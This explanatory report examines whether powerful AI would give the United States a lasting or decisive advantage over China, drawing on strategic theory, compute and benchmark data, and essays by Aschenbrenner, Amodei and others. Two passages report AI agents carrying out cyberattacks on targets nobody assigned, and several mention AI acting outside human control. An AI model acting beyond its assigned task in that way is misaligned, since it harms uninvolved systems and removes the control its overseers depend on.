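# Would powerful AI shift the balance of power toward the United States?

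## What the claim says and what it would take to be true

The United States currently leads in advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and many American officials, company executives and analysts hold that this lead could bring it a large and perhaps permanent advantage over other states, above all China. Such an advantage would shift the balance of power, which is the distribution among states of the capacity to coerce, resist and influence. The balance is relative, so a country can grow richer and better armed every year and still lose ground to a rival that grows faster.

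Much of the argument concerns systems beyond today's most capable AI models, known as frontier models. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Mitre and Predd of the American policy research organisation RAND, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks. Other definitions, including those of most contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), add that the system must work with some autonomy. These definitions all describe AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across nearly all fields. In many accounts, AGI leads to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, which is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that occurs when AI does the work of improving AI.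 All of this requires compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models.

### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that AI will favour the United States can mean different things. The mildest version is that the country makes a relative gain, for example because AI makes its economy grow somewhat faster than China's or helps its forces find targets sooner. A stronger version is lasting primacy, a clear lead over every other state that rivals cannot close for decades. The strongest is a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means that the country has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted by Mateusz, a researcher writing for the group Convergence Analysis).

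Complete world domination is a very high bar. Mateusz imagines a United States strong enough to win a war against the whole BRICS group, which includes China, Russia and India, though with sizeable losses. Such a country would have enormous bargaining power but would still fall short of Bostrom's definition. Mateusz also points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but failed to get the political outcome it wanted. Iraq is a mixed case, since American forces brought down the government within weeks but could not settle who ruled afterwards, which domination also requires.

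A first-mover advantage is a lead that comes from being first, and it may be temporary. Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent. The American monopoly lasted four years, from the first US test in 1945 to the first Soviet test in 1949, and did not lead to American rule over the Soviet Union.

The terms used in the debate make these versions easy to confuse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of the AI company OpenAI, writes about a "decisive economic and military advantage", and Dario Amodei, who heads its competitor Anthropic, writes about "robust military superiority". Mateusz treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's term. That seems hasty for Amodei's phrase, because the United States has had robust military superiority over nearly every country for decades without dominating the world.

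The evidence usually concerns the mildest version of the claim. Segal gives typical figures in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. In 2024 the United States produced forty notable AI models, China fifteen and Europe three. As of May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the linked graphics processors that train and run AI, and China had about 15 percent. This five-to-one ratio is good evidence that American developers could train and run more AI than Chinese ones in mid-2025. It doesn't show how fast Chinese developers can copy the results, whether American forces can put them to use, or whether a Chinese submarine crew could still launch its missiles, so it is not enough to conclude that the United States is about to win a race for control of the future. Segal does not draw that conclusion,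 and holds that the geopolitical effect will depend on how the technology develops.

A similar mistake is to treat China's interest in AI, which is easy to document, as enough to show that it intends to dominate the world with AI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Mateusz cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who found that the commission gave no evidence that the Chinese government meant to build AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

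Mateusz also distinguishes four propositions that advocates of racing tend to conflate: AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage; it would be good for the United States to be the one to have it; the United States can gain it soon enough under present conditions; and trying is its best option even after rivals react. Someone can accept the first and reject the other three. In particular, whether American dominance would be good has no bearing on how likely it is.

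### The present balance

The table below shows the balance of power from which any shift would start. Shares of world output and exports come from the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *Statistical Appendix* (2026), military spending from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), and warhead estimates from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). The dollar figures for output are IMF forecasts.

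| Measure | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world output at purchasing power parity, 2025 | 14.6% | 19.6% | 3.4% |
| Output at market exchange rates, 2026 forecast | $32.6 trillion | $21.5 trillion | $2.9 trillion |
| Share of world exports of goods and services, 2025 | 9.9% | 11.7% | 1.3% |
| Military spending, 2025 | $954 billion | $336 billion (estimate) | $190 billion (estimate) |
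| Share of world military spending, 2025 | 33% | 12% | 6.6% |
| Military spending as a share of national output, 2025 | 3.1% | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| Nuclear warheads in military stockpiles, January 2026 | 3,700 | 620 | 4,400 |

Whether the American or Chinese economy is larger depends on the measure. China is well ahead at purchasing power parity, which corrects for the lower cost of the same goods and labour there. At market exchange rates, the American economy is about one and a half times the size of China's. Market rates are a better guide to what a country can buy abroad, while parity is a better guide to what it can build and staff at home. China clearly leads in manufacturing, with about three-tenths of the world's value added compared with about a sixth for the United States. That lead matters for any argument in which AI designs weapons that factories must then mass-produce.

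American military spending was 2.8 times China's in 2025, down from 3.2 times the year before. That one-year drop is weak evidence of a trend, because SIPRI attributes the American fall mainly to the absence of new military aid for Ukraine. Its programme director Nan Tian, quoted in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, expects the decline to be short-lived, since Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026. The ten-year trend is a better guide. Between 2016 and 2025, spending rose 11 percent in the United States and 62 percent in China, after inflation. China's spending held steady at 1.7 percent of its output, so it has room to spend much more. SIPRI also converts at market exchange rates, which understates what China gets for its money.

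China is expanding its nuclear arsenal faster than any other country, yet according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), even 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would be only about a quarter of the present American or Russian stockpile. But the number of warheads matters less than whether a country has a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. A few hundred warheads can be enough for that.

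By these figures, the United States is the strongest single state but not a dominant one. A modest relative gain would be noticeable and could decide close contests, such as one over Taiwan. To gain a decisive advantage, the United States would have to overcome one rival's larger industrial base and two rivals' nuclear arsenals.

### How strategic studies frames a shift in power

Balance-of-power theory, the older of two standard approaches, usually holds that states fear concentrated power and act against it by arming themselves or forming alliances. If that is right, other states would try to offset an American surge in AI, and the size of the surge would be a poor guide to the final result. The theory is weaker on timing, because balancing takes years and some advocates of the decisive version expect the crucial change to happen faster.

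Power transition theory assumes a hierarchy of states led by one dominant state. It holds that the danger of war is greatest near the point where a dissatisfied challenger catches up in power, so it focuses on the relative growth of the two states over decades. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) applies this to the United States and China. It argues that scholars have tended to treat AI as a separate capability or a matter for one sector, whereas the theory derives national power from demographic, economic and political capacity, all of which AI affects. The paper's argument is conceptual, so it is more a way to organise evidence than a forecast.

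In this theory, AI that acts on the sources of power need not favour the country that invents it, which is awkward for the American claim. China's workforce is shrinking, and a country short of workers may gain more from machines that replace them. The theory also requires choosing how to measure economic size, because China's economy is already larger than America's at purchasing power parity but still smaller at market exchange rates.

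*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee drawn from a paper with Predd, describes two ways AGI could alter the balance of power. One is the wonder weapon, a sudden capability that gives its first owner a significant advantage. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's cyberdefences that a first cyber strike completely disables the enemy's ability to strike back in kind. The enemy could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the effect Mitre describes is a disturbed military balance in key theatres, which is far short of world domination.

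The other route is a systemic shift, in which AGI changes the instruments of national power generally. Mitre says it might change the contests between hiding and finding, precision and mass, and centralised and decentralised command. Inventing AGI first would not guarantee an advantage here. Citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz, Mitre argues that military innovation has historically benefited states that adopt a technology well more than states that get it first. The two routes therefore need different evidence. A lead of a few months would be very valuable if AGI produced a wonder weapon, but in a systemic shift it would matter much less than the quality of a country's armed forces, firms and institutions.

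Mitre's other three problems are more about dangers than about the balance of power. AGI might help nonexperts develop weapons of mass destruction, and it might act as an independent agent outside human control. Pursuing it might also make the world less stable, because states may act on what they believe a rival is about to achieve. Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if no such strike is technically possible. Belief in the decisive version could therefore have serious effects even if that version is false.

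### Three uncertainties

Forecasts of who gains also differ because forecasters assume different futures. Sullivan and Feldman's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, opens with three disagreements. The first is about the pace of progress. Some people expect AI to advance toward superintelligence, while others expect more uneven gains in productivity and science. The second is whether rivals can catch up quickly by imitation or whether catching up will become slower and costlier. The third is whether China is really racing to beat the United States at the frontier.

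Answering each of these three questions yes or no gives eight possible worlds, and the claim about the United States is much more plausible in some than in others. The decisive version of the claim requires fast progress that rivals find hard to copy. If copying is easy, being first brings at most a brief advantage, however fast the progress. If progress is slow, a lead at the frontier matters less than what each country does with ordinary AI.

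The question about China is harder to answer because the answer may depend on what the United States does. In early 2025, Mateusz thought that the Chinese Communist Party cared mainly about specific applications and treated AI as one major priority among many, but that this might change if the United States openly raced for dominance. That judgement is now nearly two years old. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's research site, Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to choose the scenario they consider most likely and then test their policies against more dangerous ones.

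### The chain of conditions

The claim in its strongest form depends on a series of conditions, each open to separate evidence.

1. The United States is ahead, by a margin that affects what its AI can do.
2. The lead lasts. What threatens it is spread, the movement of AI capability from the leading country to its rivals. Spread can happen through open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them, or through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its ability.
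3. The lead compounds. An intelligence explosion is one way. Another is what RAND researchers call a decisive economic advantage, where an early AI lead feeds on itself until the follower can no longer restore economic balance.
4. Capability turns into usable power. This requires adoption, the uptake of AI within one country's economy and armed forces. Many writers call both spread and adoption "diffusion", which is unfortunate, because spread erodes a lead and adoption makes it worth having. If AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, one that improves many sectors, full use could take decades.
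5. Nuclear deterrence gives way, so that no rival keeps a secure second strike. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could bring this about.
6. The American government can use the most capable AI, which private firms build and own.
7. Rivals fail to offset the advantage or to stop it in time, and the United States keeps control of its own systems.

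The weaker versions of the claim need much less.

| Condition | Relative gain | Lasting primacy | Decisive strategic advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lead | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Lead lasts | Long enough to use | For decades, or with constant renewal | Long enough to act on |
| Lead compounds | Not needed | Helpful | Almost certainly needed |
| Capability becomes usable power | Needed in some fields | Needed broadly | Needed, above all militarily |
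| Nuclear deterrence gives way | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Government can use the best AI | Some access | Needed | Needed in full |
| Rivals fail to offset it; AI stays under control | In part | Needed | Needed without exception |

The conclusion can be unlikely even if every condition is plausible. If seven conditions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be about 21 percent. The true probability could be well above that because the conditions are correlated. For example, an intelligence explosion would lengthen the lead and might also speed up weapons research and weaken rivals' responses. But a decisive advantage still requires every condition to hold. If China and Russia can still destroy American cities after anything the United States does to them, a larger American share of the world's compute strengthens the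 case for a relative gain, and perhaps for primacy, but not for a decisive advantage.

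## The argument that AI will give the United States a decisive advantage

Experts who expect very powerful AI soon disagree about whom it will empower. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes three views. The dominance doctrine holds that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. The extinction doctrine holds that people will lose control of the AI, and the replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much human work but leave the contest between states recognisable. The argument for American dominance combines the dominance doctrine with the claim that the United States will build superintelligence first.

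According to the doctrine, a small lead in AI will grow once AI takes over AI research. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons, which allow it to stop every other AI programme by threat or force. This argument assumes that the AI keeps obeying its operators. People who expect AI to cause human extinction, rather than one country's dominance, reject that assumption.

### Aschenbrenner's case

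The fullest statement of this argument is Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner argues that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, the resulting intelligence explosion could take developers from human-level to clearly superhuman systems within months, so a rival a few months behind would face qualitatively more capable AI. He then imagines a billion or more automated scientists working on weapons day and night, making a century of military progress in less than a decade.

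The 1991 Gulf War illustrates what such a gap would mean in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a 20-to-30-year lead in technologies such as guided munitions, stealth and sensors, and thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

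Whether a lead of a few years in AI becomes a military lead of decades depends on the speed of research. If military research runs at ten times its normal pace, a lead of two or three years equals twenty or thirty years of ordinary progress, which matches the Gulf War gap. A six-month lead would equal only five years. Aschenbrenner also suggests that a lead of months could be enough, but that would require either much faster progress or a weapon that works almost as soon as the AI exists. The essay's main candidate for such a weapon is hacking that could shut down an enemy's armed forces, which is close to the wonder weapon in Mitre's testimony.

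The Gulf War is a less helpful precedent than it looks. Coalition forces had spent years buying their weapons and training with them, so the comparison leaves out the time between inventing a technology and being able to fight with it. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. The overwhelming victory drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years.

Aschenbrenner argues that if AI solves robotics, robots can build more robot factories, and economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. At 30 percent, an economy doubles in under three years and grows almost fourteenfold in ten. The country leading in AI could then produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. The argument depends heavily on this step because China currently leads in manufacturing.

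The boldest claim is that the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the weapons before launch, and mass-produced interceptors would shoot down any missiles that were still launched. Aschenbrenner thinks this is likely, but admits that nobody knows the limits of science or the "many frictions" that could slow progress. Fearon expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

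Aschenbrenner argues at length that China could win, though readers often take the essay as a prediction that America will. In 2024 Huawei's chips were only two to three times worse than Nvidia's in performance per dollar, and over the previous decade China had built about as much new electricity capacity as the entire United States has. American developers had better algorithms, but their security was so poor that China could steal the algorithms, or even a finished AI system. His claim about decisive advantage therefore applies to whichever country leads, and his claim that America will be that country depends on it locking down its laboratories.

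Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China and others a deal, rather than conquer them, once it is clear that America will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and to give them a share of the benefits, and in return they would accept limits on the spread of dangerous technology. A two-year lead would also leave time to make the AI safe, while a two-month lead would leave almost none. He rejects a treaty as an alternative because he thinks a secret crash programme could too easily upset it.

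### Strategic monopoly

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) separates two outcomes that Aschenbrenner treats as one. Subnuclear dominance would let the leading state win conflicts below the nuclear level while nuclear deterrence still held. A strategic monopoly would let one state reshape world affairs on its own terms. The paper's route to such a monopoly is again AI that improves AI, which it calls intelligence recursion.

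The usual examples of AI in war, such as better drones and cyberattacks, mostly lead to subnuclear dominance. That would be a very large shift in the balance of power but fall short of a decisive advantage.

The three authors compare the advantage of a sole owner of superintelligence to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote. But the Spanish won only partly because of their steel and horses. Hernán Cortés also had many thousands of indigenous allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population.

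AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang do not recommend trying for a monopoly. They reject an American Manhattan Project for AI because they expect rivals to sabotage it. A person can therefore believe a decisive advantage is possible in principle and still think it a mistake to pursue one.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives a more political version of the argument. In the passages Mateusz quotes, a coalition of democracies secures its supply chain, builds AI quickly and keeps chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It then uses its military superiority to pressure other countries and offers them a share in the benefits of AI, until even its worst adversaries find it better to accept the bargain than to compete. Amodei hoped this might produce an "eternal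 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand. He hoped for something closer to lasting primacy than to world domination, and the coalition's lead could be temporary at first.

This plan works only if the coalition can keep China behind for long enough. Amodei gave a reason to expect this in a January 2026 essay, reported by SiliconANGLE (2026). He argued that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would probably fall within those years. This argument is specifically about the United States, and it depends on when China catches up in chip production and when the critical period occurs, both of which are hard to forecast.

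By September 2026 Amodei wanted AI to advance more slowly, for two reasons given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). The first is that AI had been progressing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and then seeking coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

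Amodei's position on China has changed less than it may seem. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. His 2026 essay still limits any slowdown for that reason. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. Amodei also wants further measures against China. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026), he predicts that they would significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years, the period "when AI becomes geopolitically most important".

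Amodei and Aschenbrenner would both use part of the American lead for safety, but neither says much about the power the United States would give up by doing so. If the United States is two years ahead and uses eighteen months of that lead for testing, it has six months left in which to gain an advantage over China. That may be a wise trade, but a forecaster should not also count the eighteen months of testing as time for gaining an advantage.

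Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted the technology commentator Xiang Ligang as saying that commercial interests lay behind Amodei's proposals. Anthropic does stand to gain from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its factual claims against other sources but does not affect whether the reasoning is sound.

### How the argument reached policy

Talk of an AI race predates the idea that winning it would be decisive. Mateusz recounts that as early as 2020, the House Armed Services Committee wanted the United States to win "the AI race", and that technology executives gave similar warnings about China in 2021 and 2023. It was usually unclear whether they meant world domination or ordinary economic competition. Mateusz dates the shift to the idea of a decisive win to 2024, when the essays by Aschenbrenner and Amodei appeared.

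In November of that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as worded in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The analogy is awkward because the original Manhattan Project was secret, while the Commission's proposal was public and could be read in Beijing.

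The Trump administration has adopted the language of a race, but its stated method is to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, among its most outspoken members on the subject, said in June 2026 that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). That week, House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks also expressed concern that China was eroding the American lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race*).

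The rhetoric was stronger by September. Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away, and that there would be "no day after tomorrow", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was leading China and everyone else. In October Bessent was milder. He criticised "alarmism" about AI but granted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

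These statements show that senior officials talk as if leadership in AI were decisive, but they are poor evidence that it is. Trump's warnings, for example, also had a domestic purpose, since they were largely aimed at people who wanted to restrict data centres or slow AI development.

Most of them also express a fear about China, which is easy to mistake for a prediction about the United States. Bessent's remark is about what would happen if China pulled ahead. Even if he is right, an American lead might only prevent that outcome, without giving the United States a decisive advantage over China.

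### The premises

The case for a decisive American advantage has nine premises, drawn from these authors' work. No one author states all nine, and Hendrycks and colleagues reject the premise about rivals.

| No. | Premise | How its advocates support it | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI will soon do most of the work of AI research | Argued, from the pace of recent progress | Any leader |
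| 2 | Automated research turns a small lead into a large one | Argued, from how the feedback should work | Any leader |
| 3 | Superintelligence compresses decades of weapons research into years | Argued in outline; assumes that experiments and testing won't slow it much | Any leader |
| 4 | The leader can build and field the weapons before rivals catch up | Mostly assumed; rests on robot factories | Any leader, though existing industry would help |
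| 5 | The weapons defeat a rival's nuclear forces | Argued, by listing possible methods | Any leader |
| 6 | The leader's AI stays under its control | Assumed, though Aschenbrenner and Amodei both treat it as a serious problem | Any leader |
| 7 | Rivals accept terms instead of attacking or sabotaging the leader | Mostly assumed | Any leader |
| 8 | The United States gets there first, by a large enough margin | Argued, on condition that it protects its chips and secrets | United States |
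| 9 | The American government can direct the AI and is willing to use the advantage | Mostly assumed | United States |

The early premises have held up better than many critics expected. Amodei's account of AI speeding up AI research in 2026 is what one would expect from Aschenbrenner's argument, though faster progress alone doesn't show that the leader's margin grows. In an old pitch deck quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. That looks doubtful, because *2028*, a policy paper Anthropic published in May 2026, still describes Chinese developers as not far behind in model intelligence. The later cycles have yet to come, so the prediction could still prove right.

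The premise about control has become harder to take for granted. The agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident were far from superintelligent, yet they attacked systems unrelated to their task. A state that planned to use AI to disarm a nuclear power would need the AI to obey much more reliably.

### Is the step to military domination shown or only asserted?

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead in AI would enable China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, replied that this argument is "more asserted than demonstrated". A country can lead in model benchmarks and trail in robotics, manufacturing or using AI in its institutions. Drones also need minerals, components, factories, trained units and transport to the battlefield, and a better model supplies none of those directly. Bauschard thinks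 a lead matters if it creates a specific gap in what one side can do to the other, such as the ability to launch cyberattacks that the victim can neither detect nor recover from.

The objection applies equally to an American lead. It also reveals a gap in the literature, which tends to list weapons that superintelligence might invent without saying how many a state would need, who would make them or how long that would take. Aschenbrenner is a partial exception because he discusses robot factories, but he doesn't estimate how quickly the first of them could be built.

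Anthropic gives the best reply, which is that when a model gains a new ability in targeting, finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating swarms, its owner could field that ability in "weeks, not years", because only the software is new. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026. The developers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Anthropic adds that frontier AI will speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI would also produce a lead in other technologies.

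This reply is convincing for cyber operations, where a better model can change the contest almost at once, but weaker for anything that has to be manufactured. New swarm software can improve the drones a country already has, but a country that has ten thousand drones and needs a million still needs another 990,000. Faster research on chips or materials shortens only one stage of a process that also includes building factories.

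Anthropic's paper doesn't support the decisive version of the claim either. The company warns that intelligence alone is not enough, and that China could overcome a deficit in model quality by integrating AI faster into its economy and security forces. It also objects to the word "race", since there may be no point at which one side has conclusively won. Anthropic hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months, provided Washington tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese developers from copying American models. At ten times the normal pace of research, that lead would be worth 10 to 20 years of progress, and only the top of that range reaches the lower end of the Gulf War gap Aschenbrenner describes.

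The newsletter ChinAI questions another of the paper's assumptions, that actions in the next two years will decide the competition because transformative AI will arrive by then. It points out that Amodei had already published a similar two-scenario warning in January 2025. By September 2026, his critical window was the next three to five years. Forecasters may reasonably revise their dates, but the claim is hard to test when the window keeps moving, unless its advocates say in advance how large a lead they expect and when.

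### What is possible and what the United States can do

Seven of the nine premises do not depend on whether the United States or China leads in AI. Evidence for them, such as a demonstration that AI can locate submerged submarines, would show that the stakes of the competition are higher, but the claim that the United States would win needs separate evidence. In arguing against racing, Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one side can win and that nothing guarantees it would be the United States.

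The argument also needs an account of how the United States would use its advantage. Mateusz observes that most advocates of racing do not explain what happens after the United States gets ahead. The United States did not attack Moscow in the 1950s to prevent the Soviet Union from catching up, and it did not strike Pyongyang in the early 2000s. Mateusz takes this as significant evidence that the United States would be unwilling to attack China over AI.

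Aschenbrenner and Amodei could answer that no attack would be necessary, because China would see that it had lost and accept a deal. But China would accept only if it believed that refusing was worse. It could refuse if American leaders were unwilling to use their new weapons, or if Chinese leaders still trusted their own nuclear forces. The precedents are not conclusive, because fear of retaliation helped restrain American leaders in both cases, and a decisive advantage is meant to remove that fear. The bargain therefore depends heavily on the premise about nuclear weapons, even though Aschenbrenner and Amodei present it as an alternative to force.

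## Measuring how far ahead the United States is

The premise that the United States will develop powerful AI first, and by a large enough margin, is the easiest of the nine to check against data. Analysts measure the margin either by inputs, such as chips and money, or by how well the finished models perform. In late 2026 the United States had about seven times as much AI computing power as China, but by most estimates its best public models were only two to eight months ahead.

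### Compute, chips, money, electricity and people

The newest figures on compute, from the research organisation Epoch AI, put 72 percent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). That ratio, about seven to one, is higher than the five to one in Segal's figures for May 2025. The difference doesn't prove that the lead grew, because Segal compares the performance of GPU clusters while Epoch tracks which countries the chips end up in. Epoch's shares also may not match who uses the chips, since a Chinese company can rent chips abroad.

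These shares could change quickly. The capacity added each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, roughly 60 percent of installed capacity at any time will be less than a year old, so a change in either country's chip supply would alter the balance within a year or two.

Chips are the main reason for the compute gap. American companies such as Nvidia design the leading AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, so the American lead depends on factories a short distance from the Chinese coast. China makes its own chips, but US export controls have left it short of compute, according to *Sharper* (2026), a collection from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation.

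The gap in private investment looks even larger. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, as reported by Caixin Global (2026), up from the $109 billion that Segal gives for 2024. The previous edition of the index put private AI investment in China at about $9 billion for 2024. These figures leave out much of what the Chinese state spends and of what large companies in both countries invest from their own profits, so they probably exaggerate the American advantage.

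China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. A shortage of chips limits this advantage for now, because extra power can't replace them. The advantage would matter much more if China could mass-produce merely adequate chips, since it has enough power to run inefficient ones.

Comparisons of talent depend on whether one counts researchers by where they trained or where they work. China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, but Segal notes that the United States attracts the most talented. Researchers who trained in China and work in the United States could also move back. China also leads in publications, with 41 percent of the top papers according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index.

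Compute is probably the best single guide to how much AI each country can run, but a poor guide to how good its models are. If quality closely followed compute, China's models would be much further behind than the tests suggest.

### Turning a score into months

The latest Stanford index counts 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China. The Chinese total is twice what Segal's figures give for 2024, which shows that China is producing more notable models, but these counts don't measure how the two countries' best models compare.

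Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

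To turn points into time, divide the gap by the rate at which the best score rises:

gap in months = 12 × (leader's score − follower's score) ÷ points gained per year

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a 7-point gap equals about six months of progress.

In Epoch's data as of 1 September 2026, the highest-scoring Chinese model is Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, with 157.3. The leading American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, has 162.5. The difference of 5.2 points converts to about four and a half months. The gap is nearly the same when measured by release dates, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored higher than Kimi K3, was released 133 days before it. Both scores are uncertain, and Epoch's 90 percent ranges for the two models just overlap, so the true gap could be close to zero or about twice as large.

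Repeating the calculation for November overstates the lead. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, which is 16.7 points above Kimi K3 and converts to 14 months, but only eight months had passed since GPT-5.4 Pro beat Kimi K3's score. The conversion is too high because progress at the frontier had sped up. The record rose 11.5 points between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, about twice the earlier rate. At that pace, a 7-point gap equals only three months. However, two models are weak evidence of a new trend, and 174 was still just inside the range that Epoch's earlier trend predicted for that week.

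The same problem appears in Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models in early 2026, which lagged by 8 points and by four months on average. At 14 points a year, an 8-point lag should equal about seven months. Comparing dates is safer than converting points into months when progress is uneven.

Percentages can make a substantial American lead look like a tie. Caixin Global reports that the Stanford index puts the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3 percent. China's Kimi K3 also scored about 3 percent below the American model Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). But GPT-5 is only 8 percent below Fable 5 on the same scale, even though ten months of rapid progress separate those two models.

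### Newer models and government tests

Moonshot has since replaced Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it unveiled on 23 October (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). It published the weights on 4 November. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the new model's lag by finding the first day on which a public proprietary model had matched its score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

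Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Counting from 23 October, when customers could first use it, the lag was 52 days. As Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it, "the gap resets every release cycle". The gap is smaller just after a Chinese release than just before the next one, so people can choose a date that gives the result they want.

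On another index from Artificial Analysis, the measured gap changed quickly. In October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53, according to the software developer Simon Willison. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). New American models came out in between, but Raschka also notes that the index's tests change from version to version, so the two gaps may not be comparable.

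In Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, so China leads the United States by about three months among models that anyone can download.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, usually finds longer gaps. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). Epoch's data give almost the same figure for that model, but they put another Chinese model released the same week, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, only about five months behind. Eight months is therefore a better estimate of DeepSeek's lag than of China's.

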